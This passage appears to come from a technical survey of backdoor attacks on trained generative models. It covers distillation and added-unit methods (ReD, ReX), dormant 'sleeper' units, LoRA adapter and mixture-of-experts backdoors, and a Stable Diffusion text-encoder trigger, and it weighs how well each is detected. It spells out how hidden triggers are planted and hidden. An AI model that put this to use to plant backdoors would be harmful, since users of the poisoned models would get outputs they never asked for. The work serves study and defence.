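ReD adds no units to the network, so the retraining must form something like h from parameters that already help produce ordinary images. The attack is possible only if the network has spare capacity, meaning it can represent more than its ordinary task requires.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a version of this claim for two-class classifiers. They define memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a classifier of a given type could label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

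For example, suppose a classifier receives two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and answers yes when x₁ + w·x₂ is positive. In ordinary data, x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and x₂ is always 0. These data place no limit on w, because it is always multiplied by 0. If w is 5, an attacker who changes x₂ from 0 to 1 gets a yes for every ordinary value of x₁. Like h in the toy generator, x₂ has no effect on ordinary inputs but is available to the attacker.

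If the memorization capacity is zero, no backdoor of the kind Manoj and Blum study can exist. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates this result and adds that a capacity of at least k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. Manoj and Blum also show that the attacker may not need to know the data. If a linear classifier has many more dimensions than ordinary data occupy, and a clear margin separates the classes, a change in a random direction is very likely to work as a trigger.

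These theorems concern an attacker who adds mislabelled examples to someone else's training set, and a learner who then picks a classifier with the fewest errors on that set. They do not cover generators or ReD. They support the same explanation, but they do not show how to calculate how much spare capacity a particular image generator has.

Compression experiments suggest that many generators have far more parameters than they need to produce roughly the same images. Aguinaldo and colleagues made students 1,669 times smaller than the teacher for handwritten digits, 58 times smaller for small photographs and 87 times smaller for celebrity faces. The smallest digit student kept 83% of its teacher's Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify. The images became blurrier as the students got smaller, so the removed parameters had contributed something to image quality.

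Rawat and colleagues found that varying λ over a wide range made only a limited difference, which they attribute to the size of their GAN generators (more than 2.3 million parameters). They expect that much smaller models would need a more careful balance, yet they also backdoored a VAE decoder with only 195,000 parameters. Because the two models differ in design as well as size, we can't tell from these results how small a generator must be before the two aims conflict. However, the results do show that having a tenth as many parameters doesn't reliably protect a model.

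### Three ways of having no data

Researchers describe quite different attacks as working without the training data. Some use no examples, some use similar data from elsewhere, and some reconstruct examples from the model.

When the target is a single picture, ReD belongs to the first group, because the ordinary inputs come from a random number generator. Comparable attacks exist for classifiers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) plant the backdoor without retraining the model, so they need no examples.

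The data ReD needs depends on what the generator takes as input. BigGAN also needs a class label, which an attacker can pick from a list. A text-to-image model needs a prompt, and no simple formula produces the prompts that people write. To distil the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, an attacker would therefore need a collection of written prompts, but none of the original images.

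Attackers of classifiers have to find or make realistic inputs. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) first tried substitute data on a face-recognition network. They added the trigger to each picture in a public collection of faces and continued training the network on these pictures. The trigger then worked on 99% of the public faces but only 36% of the original data. According to them, this kind of training changes the parameters only slightly, to preserve what the network has already learned, and this was not enough to override its strong response to the people it was built to recognise.

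They then reconstructed training examples from the network itself. They started with the average of many public faces, which the network did not match strongly with anybody, and adjusted its pixels until the network gave a score close to 1 for one person in the original training data. Repeating this for everyone the network could recognise produced a complete artificial training set. Most of the pictures looked nothing like the people they stood for, but the network classified them as it would real photographs of those people.

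Liu and colleagues used each reconstructed picture twice. One version had no trigger and kept its own label, which taught the network to keep recognising that person. The other had the trigger and was labelled as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. These two versions serve the same purposes as ReD's stealth and fidelity losses. In one example with the face network, the trigger worked on 98.5% of the original pictures. Across five networks, for tasks ranging from speech recognition to driving, the attack increased errors on ordinary test data by 2.35% on average.

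In the face example, smoothing the reconstructed pictures raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.7% to 71.4%. Unsmoothed pictures contained sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network could treat as features of a face. The substitute-data attempt had scored slightly higher, at 73.5%, because it had changed the network less.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, applied the same reconstruction step to medical models, including one that classifies heartbeats from electrical recordings. They averaged many recordings from a public data set, then adjusted the result for each type of heartbeat until the model assigned it to that type with a score close to 1. They state that they assume the attacker has relevant public data. The face attack relied on the same assumption for its starting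 picture, so both attacks need data, unlike ReD.

*Dark Distillation* (2025) still uses reconstruction, but it attacks distilled data sets rather than distilled models. A distilled data set is a small artificial set that developers use in place of a much larger one. The attacker obtains only the small set, trains a model on it, and uses that model to reconstruct stand-ins for the real images. The stand-ins do not need to match the real images pixel by pixel, as long as they produce similar internal features, much as the reconstructed faces did.

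Someone retraining a GAN does not face this problem. In ReD, the latent inputs follow exactly the distribution that users sample from, and the target outputs are exactly what the original model would have produced. This makes a trained plain GAN easier than a classifier to retrain without data, although it is harder to backdoor through its training set.

### Where the imitation falls short

The attacker can't compute the stealth loss over every possible z, so they estimate it from a finite number of draws. The copy's output matches the original's on those draws, and usually on others like them, but the objective doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere. The average error can also be small when the error on a rare input is large. In the toy example, the output on the trigger is off by 4, but the expected distortion is only 0.006. For the same reason, an accidental error in a rarely sampled region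 would go unnoticed. So would the copy's failure to reproduce a backdoor already present in the original, which is why defenders have considered distillation as a cure.

This would get worse if the attacker and the user drew inputs differently. Chang and Lu trained their student on BigGAN's usual truncated inputs, in which any number more than two standard deviations from zero is replaced by a new draw. If a user drew from the full normal distribution instead, only about one latent input in 390 would have all 128 of its numbers inside the range the student had seen. The student might still produce good images, since networks often cope with inputs slightly outside their training range, but its training would give no assurance that it would. Someone using ReD takes the same risk if the victim samples z in an unexpected way.

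Squared distance is also a crude measure of whether two images look alike. Suppose a student cannot tell whether a pen stroke should cover a certain pixel, and the right brightness is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. It minimizes the squared error by always answering 0.5, which is grey, so small students produce blurry pictures. Aguinaldo and colleagues got sharper ones by adding the ordinary GAN loss, and Chang and Lu by adding a discriminator and comparing internal features. ReD has less of this problem when the copy starts as an exact duplicate with the same number of parameters. Retraining can still do noticeable damage. On a piano music generator, ReD disturbed ordinary outputs far more than the method of adding parameters did.

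Even a perfect imitation would reproduce the original's faults. Chang and Lu noticed that BigGAN left out some kinds of picture within certain classes, a common GAN fault called mode dropping. A student trained only on BigGAN's output would leave them out too, so Chang and Lu also trained theirs on real photographs. An attacker without data cannot make that correction, but has little reason to want it, because a victim who compares the backdoored copy with the original would expect both to have the same gaps.

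## How can added parameters leave ordinary outputs unchanged?

A retrained copy carries the backdoor in the same parameters that produce ordinary images, so the two tasks can interfere. Retraining with expansion (ReX), the third attack by Rawat and colleagues, avoids most of this interference. The attacker freezes all the clean generator's parameters, adds new units to several of its layers, and trains only the new parameters. The network adds the new units' results to those of the old ones, so freezing alone does not guarantee that ordinary outputs stay the same. The attacker must also train the new units to contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs.

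### Old and new units side by side

A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and returns σ(Wx + b). W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases (one for each unit), and σ is a fixed function, such as ReLU, that acts on each number separately. In ReX, the attacker picks consecutive layers and adds units to all but the last. The table shows three such layers, with a star on the new parameters. A semicolon starts a new row of blocks.

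| Layer in the run | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| First | [W₁ ; W₁*] | [b₁ ; b₁*] |
| Middle | [W₂ 0 ; 0 W₂*] | [b₂ ; b₂*] |
| Last | [W₃ W₃*] | b₃ |

In the first layer, one matrix sits above the other, so old and new units receive the same input. In the middle layer, the two blocks of zeros prevent old and new units from feeding each other. A longer run has more middle layers of the same form. In the last layer, the matrices sit side by side, so each unit adds up what it receives from both groups. This layer has no new units or biases. Its output has the same length as before, so the rest of the generator can process it as usual.

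A forward pass through the run starts with an input x. The old units compute

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), then h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

The new units compute, separately,

h₁* = σ(W₁*x + b₁*), then h₂* = σ(W₂*h₁* + b₂*)

The last layer adds the two contributions before it applies σ:

output = σ(W₃h₂ + W₃*h₂* + b₃)

If W₃*h₂* is zero, the output matches the original generator's exactly. On the trigger, the old units still contribute to an ordinary image, so the new units must supply the difference between that contribution and the target. For example, if the old units bring a sum to 5 and the target needs 3, the new units must add −2. Rawat and colleagues suspect that this made ReX less faithful than the distilled copy when the target was a family of clothing pictures, because the new units had to learn the difference between two kinds of image.

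### A dormant unit

The previous section's toy generator returns its single input unchanged. Suppose an attacker adds one unit, ReLU(z − 5), with an output weight of 4:

G*(z) = z + 4·ReLU(z − 5)

At z = 1, the unit receives −4 and returns 0, so the output is still 1. At z = 6, it returns 1 and adds 4, so the output is 10 instead of 6. A standard normal input exceeds 5 with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A user who generates a million outputs therefore has about a 25% chance of getting at least one changed by the unit, and the change would probably be small. The expected distortion is about 0.0000003.

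The bias of −5 would look odd to someone who knows that the inputs are standard normal, because it makes the unit ignore everything below 5. Rawat and colleagues list excessive biases as a possible sign of a backdoor whose trigger is an extreme outlier. But the size of a bias can mislead on its own. ReLU(0.1z − 0.5) with an output weight of 40 does the same thing with a bias of only −0.5, so an inspector should compare each bias with the weights of the same unit.

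With 100 latent numbers, the trigger need not be an outlier. A random list of 100 standard normal numbers typically lies at a distance of about 10 from zero. Suppose a unit measures how far an input extends in the direction of one such list. For other random draws, this measurement follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 5 only about 3 times in 10 million. For the chosen list, it is about 10. A unit with a threshold of 5 would therefore respond to the chosen list and almost never to other random draws.

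An inspector could still notice that the unit almost never switches on. Rawat and colleagues call such units "sleeper" neurons and suggest looking for units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. A clean network can also contain idle units, so finding one justifies a closer look but does not prove a backdoor exists.

### Why freezing is not enough

A different unit could have the same effect on the trigger but distort ordinary outputs much more. ReLU(z − 1) with an output weight of 0.8 also adds 4 at z = 6, but it changes about 16% of ordinary outputs. Its expected distortion is about 0.05, more than 100,000 times that of the first unit, although both units leave the original generator intact.

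The attacker therefore trains the new parameters with the same two-part objective used for the distilled copy, except that the stealth term now penalises whatever the new units add to ordinary images.

In a real network, a unit may not switch off completely. Rawat and colleagues' digit GAN uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small fraction instead of setting them to zero. With a leak of 1%, the toy unit would return −0.04 at z = 1 and change the output from 1 to 0.84. Training would have to shrink these contributions or make them cancel out across units.

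Ordinary outputs therefore stay only approximately the same, and anyone who has the original model can measure the difference. For the digit GAN, Rawat and colleagues report an expected distortion of 0.005 in one table and 0.0839 in another, for what appears to be the same experiment, and do not explain the discrepancy. Both values are tiny compared with the squared distance of about 1,800 between the devil's face and the nearest ordinary digit.

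### Comparison with a gate and a distilled copy

After ReX, the computation graph is a single chain of standard layers, some wider than before, with no second path or switch like a gate's. The blocks of zeros in the weight matrices now keep the two groups of units separate.

These zero weights can reveal the attack. Rawat and colleagues doubled the size of the internal layers in small image generators. When a middle layer has as many new units as old ones, half of its weights must be zero, whereas ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. They found that this pattern revealed ReX in the small models, although the weights they added to StyleGAN looked normal. Because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, the zeros may not form neat blocks in the matrix, so an inspector should check whether the units split into groups that do not feed each other.

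The extra width is a weaker clue. Rawat and colleagues point out that published generators for similar tasks can differ tenfold in parameter count, so it is hard to say what size is normal.

An inspector who has the published original can do much better by comparing it with the suspect model. In a distilled copy, existing parameters would have changed, which might resemble ordinary fine-tuning. A ReX model would contain every original parameter unchanged, along with rows and columns that the original lacks. Deleting these additions would restore the clean generator exactly. The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original, which a recipient may not have if they don't know which model the attacker started from.

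Although ReX widens the network, its backdoor depends on the trained values of the new parameters. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes backdoors built into the network's structure instead. In one test it cites, researchers reset all of a classifier's weights and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time. Resetting a ReX model and retraining it on clean data should remove the backdoor and leave a generator that is just wider than necessary, but the owner would have to repeat the training.

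### Small modules in classifiers

Tang and colleagues had already used an added module to backdoor classifiers. Their module, TrojanNet, has 32 units in four layers and 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a standard image classifier. It reads one small patch of the image, and a final layer combines its scores, weighted 0.7, with the original classifier's, weighted 0.3.

When the patch contains a trigger, the module gives the target class a score of 1, which adds 0.7 to that class's total. No other class can get more than 0.3 from the original classifier, so the target class ranks first. When there is no trigger, the module should return zeros, which leaves the original ranking unchanged. The trigger worked every time in four image-recognition tasks, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

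This design is closer to a gate than ReX is, because the module runs on a separate path and the final layer acts much like a switch. A classifier's output is also easier to preserve, because a small unwanted contribution may not change which class scores highest, while in a generator it can change the image.

Two existing detectors, Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, scored the infected models about the same as clean ones. Both depend on gradients, which describe how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Tang and colleagues had trained the module to return zeros on ordinary image patches, which removed most of the gradient signal. The dormant unit in the toy generator likewise contributes nothing to the slope near z = 1. Tang and colleagues then searched for the smallest input pattern that strongly activates each hidden unit. In a preliminary test, this located the trigger, because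 the module's units respond to much smaller patterns than normal units do.

An attacker can also build a module from units already in the network. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Qi, Xie and colleagues overwrote a narrow strip of a classifier with a small network that responds strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to ordinary images. They set the weights between the strip and the rest of the network to zero, as ReX does in its middle layers, and connected the strip to the target class. The model stays the same size but loses whatever the overwritten units contributed.

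The loss of accuracy depends on how much spare capacity the model has. On small photographs, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16 but 9.37 for MobileNet-V2, a compact network. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the losses were 1.28 and 13.56 points. In each case, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. ReX avoids this loss by adding its own units, but an inspector can find them.

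The practical lesson for defenders is to check the integrity of model files. Qi and colleagues note that practitioners seldom take such checks seriously. A check can show that somebody has changed a file since its publication, but it offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

Some language models, called mixture-of-experts models, already contain many subnetworks, or experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. *BadMoE* (2025) targets experts that a given task rarely uses. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) ties triggers to particular routes through the experts and claims high success rates with no loss of performance on clean inputs. Both attacks use existing experts, so they resemble subnet replacement more than ReX.

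### Adapters for image generators

The closest counterpart to ReX in current image generation is the LoRA adapter. If h is the input to an altered layer, W is the layer's frozen weights and ΔW is the adapter's change to them, the layer computes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

People share adapters as small separate files and load them into a base model they already have. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 Hugging Face survey in which more than 70% of 10,000 published image-generation models were based on LoRA.

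The adapter has no activation function of its own, so it cannot add nothing below a threshold and something above it. In the toy generator, an adapter could only add a multiple of z. To add 4 at z = 6, it would have to add 0.67 at z = 1, so every ordinary output would change. In a large model, the adapter has to rely on the trigger pointing in a different direction from ordinary inputs, or on the activation functions in other layers.

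In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted a Stable Diffusion adapter that would draw a car for the prompt "car" and something else, such as a cat, for "cool car". These prompts have similar representations inside the model, and an adapter trained directly on a mixture of normal and malicious examples produced the hidden target only 5.4% of the time.

Their method, MasqLoRA, raised the rate to 99.8% by moving the model's representation of the trigger phrase towards that of the target concept. The frozen model can already draw a cat, so the adapter only has to redirect the request. The new units in Rawat and colleagues' digit generator had to produce an image the clean model could not draw, the devil's face. MasqLoRA also needs more material than ReX with a single target, because the attacker trains the adapter on ordinary captioned images so that it performs its advertised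 function.

Here too, ordinary outputs stayed only approximately the same. MasqLoRA scored 31.4 on how well images match ordinary prompts, compared with 32.4 for a benign adapter. When Lyu and colleagues gave the redirection too much weight in training, plain requests for a car began to produce cats.

Because an adapter is separate from the base model, a defender can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Lyu and colleagues measured how similar the model's representations of "car" and "cool car" were in each case. A benign adapter changed the similarity only slightly, while the malicious one made it drop sharply. This test works only if the defender's test phrases include the trigger.

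Liu and Zhang avoid guessing the trigger by scanning the model's whole vocabulary. For each token (a word or part of a word), they measure how strongly the adapter responds. They argue that if a trigger appears in many training captions, repeated updates push ΔW towards a form that responds most to the trigger's representation. For example, if the trigger has the representation (1, 0) and an unrelated token has (0.2, 0.98), the adapter would respond five times as strongly to the trigger.

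In tests, the scanner flagged 96.6% of 840 backdoored adapters and 11% of 840 benign ones. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, the five highest-ranked tokens included all or part of the trigger.

If backdoors are rare, most of the adapters the scanner flags will be benign. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 adapters had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 97 of them and roughly 1,080 benign ones. A platform would then have to test the suggested triggers to find the real backdoors. The scanner also requires the base model and a set of benign adapters for comparison, and these results cover only the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. The method can't be applied directly to a GAN because it relies on a finite vocabulary, and a GAN has too many possible latent inputs to try them all.

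## How well did the methods work when tested?

Rawat and colleagues tested ReD, the distilled copy, and ReX, the copy with added parameters, on three small image generators and a generator of piano music. They also tried a variant of ReX on StyleGAN. On the small image generators, both methods reproduced a single target picture almost perfectly and barely changed ordinary images. On harder targets, ReD reproduced a whole family of pictures more faithfully, while ReX changed ordinary outputs less. No other group appears to have published a replication of these results.

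### Three small image generators

Two of the generators were GANs of a mid-2010s design called DCGAN. One generated handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The other was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The third was the decoder of a VAE that also generated digits. All three took 100 random numbers as input.

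Rawat and colleagues chose the devil's face as the target because it looks nothing like the images in either set. They drew five random latent inputs as triggers, ran a separate attack for each, and averaged the results. For comparison, the table includes TrAIL, which trains a generator from scratch on the full data.

| Generator | Version | Target distortion | FID | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
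| Digit GAN | Clean | – | 7.68 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | – |
| | ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.110 |
| | ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.005 |
| Photograph GAN | Clean | – | 51.4 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 2.261 | 53.6 | – |
| | ReD | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1.314 |
| | ReX | 0.003 | 51.6 | 0.003 |
| Digit VAE | Clean | – | 35.8 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 1.996 | 36.4 | – |
| | ReD | 0.042 | 36.5 | 2.055 |
| | ReX | 0.509 | 35.8 | 0.0001 |

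Both distortion measures sum the squared errors over a digit's 784 pixels. If brightness runs from −1 to 1, as is usual for this kind of GAN, a target distortion of 0.407 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 per pixel, or 1% of the full range. ReD's 0.008 corresponds to about 0.2% of the range, and a viewer would struggle to see either error.

ReD's fifty-fold lead on the digit GAN therefore has little practical importance. It may also have little to do with the methods themselves. Rawat and colleagues stopped each attack once its fidelity passed a set threshold, so the figures depend partly on when training stopped. On the photographs, the two methods came equally close to the target.

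The expected distortions are just as small visually. By the same conversion, ReD changed a typical pixel of an ordinary digit by 0.6% of the brightness range. ReX changed it by about 0.1%, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

FID works differently, because it never compares two images directly. It passes each image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features. It then compares the features of the generated images, as a group, with those of the real ones. With only one feature, the formula would be

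FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' averages and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure spread. If the generated images had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the real ones had 2 and 1.5, the score would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The real score extends this to many features at once and also takes account of how they vary together.

On the digits, FID improved from 7.68 to about 7 with both attacks, but ReX is very unlikely to have made the generator better. Its ordinary images were nearly identical to the clean generator's, so the two generators should have had nearly identical scores, as they did for the VAE. More likely, the clean score came from a different random sample or a separate run. Differences of less than a point on this test are therefore weak evidence of a change in quality.

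The size of ReX's advantage on the digit GAN is also uncertain. Its expected distortion was 22 times lower than ReD's if the 0.005 in the table above is right, but only 1.3 times lower if the paper's other figure, 0.0839, is right. The advantage is clearer on the other two generators, where ReX's expected distortion was about 470 times lower than ReD's on the photographs and more than 10,000 times lower on the VAE.

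Neither method needed the original training data, yet both were more faithful than TrAIL on the photographs and the VAE. They had the advantage of starting from a finished generator, whereas TrAIL has to train the generator to draw ordinary images and plant the target at the same time. TrAIL also proved fragile when Rawat and colleagues tried three kinds of position for the trigger among the possible latent inputs. At one of them, TrAIL ruined the digit GAN, raising its FID to 278.

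ReD and ReX reproduced the target at all three positions. Rawat and colleagues write that ReD's FID did not worsen, but they report it rising from 51.5 to 56.0 on the photographs at one position, with an expected distortion of 5.9. ReX's FID stayed between 51.6 and 52.7.

### A larger set of triggers and a second family of images

A single trigger with a single target is the easiest case, because the network's output has to change for only one input. Rawat and colleagues next gave the digit GAN an infinite set of triggers, namely every list of 100 numbers whose first 50 entries are zero. All were supposed to produce the same devil's face.

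The average target distortion rose to 7.8 for ReD and 22.7 for ReX, or about 5% and 9% of the brightness range per pixel. The expected distortions were 1.7 and 0.49. An average of 22.7 could mean that every devil's face had slight flaws, or that about one trigger in 80 failed completely and produced an ordinary digit while the rest worked perfectly. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker with only one chance to use the backdoor.

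In a harder test, each trigger had to produce a different picture of clothing. The target pictures came from the clothing generator described earlier, a GAN trained on the small greyscale pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Rawat and colleagues had changed the dataset's usual black background to white. They then generated 60,000 images from triggers and 60,000 from ordinary inputs.

| Generator | FID of the clothing | Expected distortion of the digits |
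|---|---|---|
| Dedicated clothing GAN | 0.412 | – |
| ReD | 0.974 | 17.3 |
| ReX | 3.665 | 0.86 |

The dedicated GAN is the benchmark here because the attacks learned from its outputs. ReD's score was fairly close to the dedicated GAN's, while ReX's was much further away. These scores are not comparable with the clean digit GAN's 7.68, because they measure distance from a different set of real images.

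ReD produced better images of clothing but changed the digits more. Its expected distortion was more than 150 times its value with a single target, and corresponds to an error of about 7% of the brightness range per pixel. Rawat and colleagues describe both attacks as highly stealthy, which is fair for ReX but harder to accept for ReD on this evidence. They judged stealth here by expected distortion alone, which measures how much the digits changed but not whether they got worse, since a slightly thicker seven can be just as good.

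### Piano music

WaveGAN is a GAN that produces sound. Rawat and colleagues took a version that generates one-second excerpts of Bach piano music, each a list of 16,384 numbers. The target was one second of drumming, and they planted it at ten triggers.

ReD and ReX reproduced the drums about equally well, with target distortions of 0.43 and 0.42. ReD distorted the piano music far more, with an expected distortion of 3,028.9, compared with 1.4 for ReX.

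A sound has about 21 times as many values as a digit image, so 3,028.9 is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, but it is still large. If the values run from −1 to 1, it amounts to a typical error of 0.43 per value, which is about how much two unrelated sounds with a typical strength of 0.3 would differ.

The copy might still have been generating good piano music, even though its waveform no longer matched the original's. Squared distance is a poor guide to what people hear. Delaying a steady tone by half a cycle, for example, produces the largest squared distance that any delay can, yet the tone sounds the same. A listening test could settle the question, but Rawat and colleagues report only the two distances. No such test is needed for ReX, because an error of 1.4 over 16,384 values leaves the waveform almost unchanged.

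### StyleGAN

The test on StyleGAN was the closest to a realistic case. StyleGAN generates 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces and has 26.2 million trainable parameters. Rawat and colleagues wanted it to draw a stop sign when it received one particular random input.

Rawat and colleagues used a variant of ReX that depends on StyleGAN's design. StyleGAN first converts the 512 latent numbers into a second list of 512. A fixed step then copies that list to 18 places in the part of the network that draws the image. If these places receive 18 different lists instead, the network can draw many things other than faces, including a passable stop sign. They replaced the copying step with a trained layer that supplies the right 18 lists for the trigger and close copies of the usual list for every other input.

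The new layer has 512 × 18 × 512 weights, or about 4.7 million, which makes the model roughly 18% larger. The attack took less than a day on one V100 graphics processor, compared with the reported 41 days or more for training the model.

The stop sign was recognisable but had flaws in its centre and along the bottom of the background. The same flaws appeared when Rawat and colleagues fed the 18 lists in directly, so the new layer did not cause them. They came from the difficulty of making a face generator draw a stop sign.

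Ordinary faces changed by just over 2% per pixel on average across 10,000 images. ReX changed the digits less, and the variant's design may explain the difference. In the standard version of ReX, the old units still produce the ordinary image, but in StyleGAN every ordinary face depends on the new layer, so any error in its copies reaches the image. A 2% average could be an even shift of about five brightness levels, which few people would notice, or a 20% change to a tenth of the face.

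### What each method gives up

ReX had lower expected distortion in all six tests that included both methods. ReD was about as faithful as ReX or more faithful in each of them, and its lead mattered most with the clothing. An attacker who wants to hide one picture could succeed with either method. To hide a whole family of outputs, the attacker would have to choose between ReD, which reproduces the hidden outputs more faithfully, and ReX, which better preserves the ordinary ones.

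ReX's lower distortion is less useful to an attacker than one might expect from the ratios, because only a recipient who has the clean generator can measure it, and that recipient could more easily find ReX's extra parameters by comparing the two files. A recipient without the clean generator can judge only whether the outputs look right. On the small image generators, ReD and ReX had similar FIDs, so this recipient would have little reason to suspect one more than the other.

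The advantage matters when ReD changes the outputs so much that their quality drops, as may have happened in the piano test. Rawat and colleagues did not report a ReD attack on StyleGAN, so there is no direct comparison on a large image model.

### Rare failures

Averages and group scores are badly suited to finding rare failures, such as those a badly hidden backdoor would cause. Suppose one ordinary output in 10,000 were a devil's face, and that it scored 20 on a feature where real digits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The generated images would have an average of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 1.02 on that feature, giving a one-feature FID of only about 0.0004. The effect on the full score would depend on the other features, but a company that produced a million images would get about 100 devil's faces.

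Expected distortion gives a tighter limit on how often the target appears among ordinary outputs when the target is far from the normal data. Even the nearest ordinary digit was at a squared distance of about 1,800 from the devil's face, so a rate of more than three devil's faces per million ordinary outputs would by itself push the expected distortion above ReX's 0.005. This limit holds only for the true average, which researchers have to estimate from a sample. At a rate of three in a million, a sample of 60,000 images would most likely contain no devil's faces.

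Rawat and colleagues also generated images from inputs along a path through the trigger for the digit GAN and StyleGAN. The output switched abruptly from ordinary images to the target and back, which suggests that the affected region is small. As a test of detection, they also searched a million ordinary outputs for the target.

### One group, a few unusual targets and older models

The four targets (a devil's face, clothing, drums and a stop sign) were all unlike the model's normal output, so they are good tests of whether a network can store something foreign to it. They don't cover the less obvious attacks that Rawat and colleagues also warn about, such as a generator of anonymised records that hides real personal data. Fidelity might be easier to achieve when the target resembles normal output, but a researcher would need other measures to judge the harm.

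The image models were modest even for 2021. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the clean GAN had an FID of 51.4, while a GAN that Salem and colleagues had backdoored during training scored 8.7. The two groups may have calculated FID differently, and Salem and colleagues gave their generator the class of each image to draw, which makes the task easier. Still, small changes are easier to overlook when a generator's pictures are already poor. Of the models in the 2021 paper, only StyleGAN produced images that could pass for real photographs, and ReD was not used to attack it.

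Salem and colleagues' experiments offer some independent support. In their main tests, however, the hidden outputs were a subset of the normal ones, such as the digits 0 to 4 or only the female faces, which is an easier target than a devil's face. They also controlled the training, so their results do not show that someone can add a backdoor to a finished generator.

The 2021 paper's public code release, *devil in GAN*, consists of two demonstrations from the work, so it gives other researchers a partial starting point for repeating the experiments. Later papers on GANs have pursued different attacks. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) hides a backdoor in the weights of a GAN that makes extra training images for a classifier, with the aim of planting a backdoor in the classifier. Its tests used MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

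In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) trained a GAN on a single picture while another network slightly altered that picture in some training steps. They report that the poisoned outputs could look better than clean ones, and they measured the attack's success with a score they designed. With only one training picture, nobody can check whether the generator still produces a normal variety of images. The attacker also controls the training from the start, so the experiment has almost no bearing on ReD or ReX.

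*I2I Backdoor* (2024) studies networks that turn one image into another. It cites the 2021 paper but does not test that paper's methods. It argues that earlier GAN attacks cannot be applied or compared in its setting because these networks have no generator and discriminator. That objection applies to Salem and colleagues' method but not to ReD or ReX, which use no discriminator. An attacker with a supply of input images could write the same two-part objective for an image-to-image network, so a comparison was possible in principle.

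Most later work has moved to diffusion models, where *BackdoorDM* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing attacks by different groups. ReD and ReX seem never to have been compared in this way, and the 2021 paper remains the main evidence for how well they work.

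## Do the methods carry over to text-to-image and language models?

Distillation works on text-to-image models with few changes, and the attacker still doesn't need the original training data. An attacker can use a version of ReD's two-part objective to backdoor Stable Diffusion's text encoder in under two minutes. Without any training, an attacker can also backdoor a model that takes prompts by calculating new values for a small share of its parameters. Like MasqLoRA, both attacks redirect a request to something the model can already draw.

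### What a prompt changes

The trigger of a backdoored GAN is usually a list of numbers, and an attacker must control or predict the latent input to use it. In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a single character in the prompt, and someone other than the attacker can type it. A user might copy a prompt from a website or accept changes from a tool advertised as improving prompts. Some triggers are phrases that users would type anyway.

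The random noise still changes with every image, so a trigger in the prompt has to work with any noise. Attackers therefore usually try to make the model produce pictures that match a description, such as "a photo of a cat", rather than one stored picture. This fits the first part of Proposition 1, because each combination of prompt and noise counts as a separate trigger and can produce a different picture.

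Strict stealth is harder to achieve with text because any prompt that somebody might write has a probability above zero, whereas a single point in a continuous latent space has probability zero. If one ordinary prompt in ten million contained the trigger by accident, a service that handled 50 million prompts would produce about five images that users hadn't asked for. The rate depends on who uses the model, since a trigger such as a Cyrillic o is rare in English prompts but common in Russian ones.

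Stealth is also harder to measure, because the hidden output may be a normal-looking image that doesn't match the prompt. Suppose a model drew cats for all dog prompts and dogs for all cat prompts. On a test with equal numbers of each, FID would hardly change, because it compares images only as groups. Researchers therefore also check whether each image matches its prompt.

### A distilled text encoder

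Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn a prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides the denoising network. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

They began with two identical encoders, a frozen teacher E and a student E*. They then trained the student to minimise the average of

d(E*(w), E(w)) + β·d(E*(v with trigger), E(target prompt))

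Here w and v are ordinary prompts, and d is small when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The first term is the stealth loss, the second is the fidelity loss, and β has the same role as λ in ReD. The attacker needs no pictures because the teacher also supplies the target, by encoding a hidden description, whereas ReD needs the picture itself when the target is a single hidden picture.

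In one example, the prompt asks for boats on a lake and contains a Cyrillic o in place of a Latin one. The student gives this prompt roughly the embedding that the teacher gives to a description of the singer Rick Astley, so the rest of the model draws the singer. In a second version of the attack, the trigger keeps the original request and adds to it, for example by making the picture black and white.

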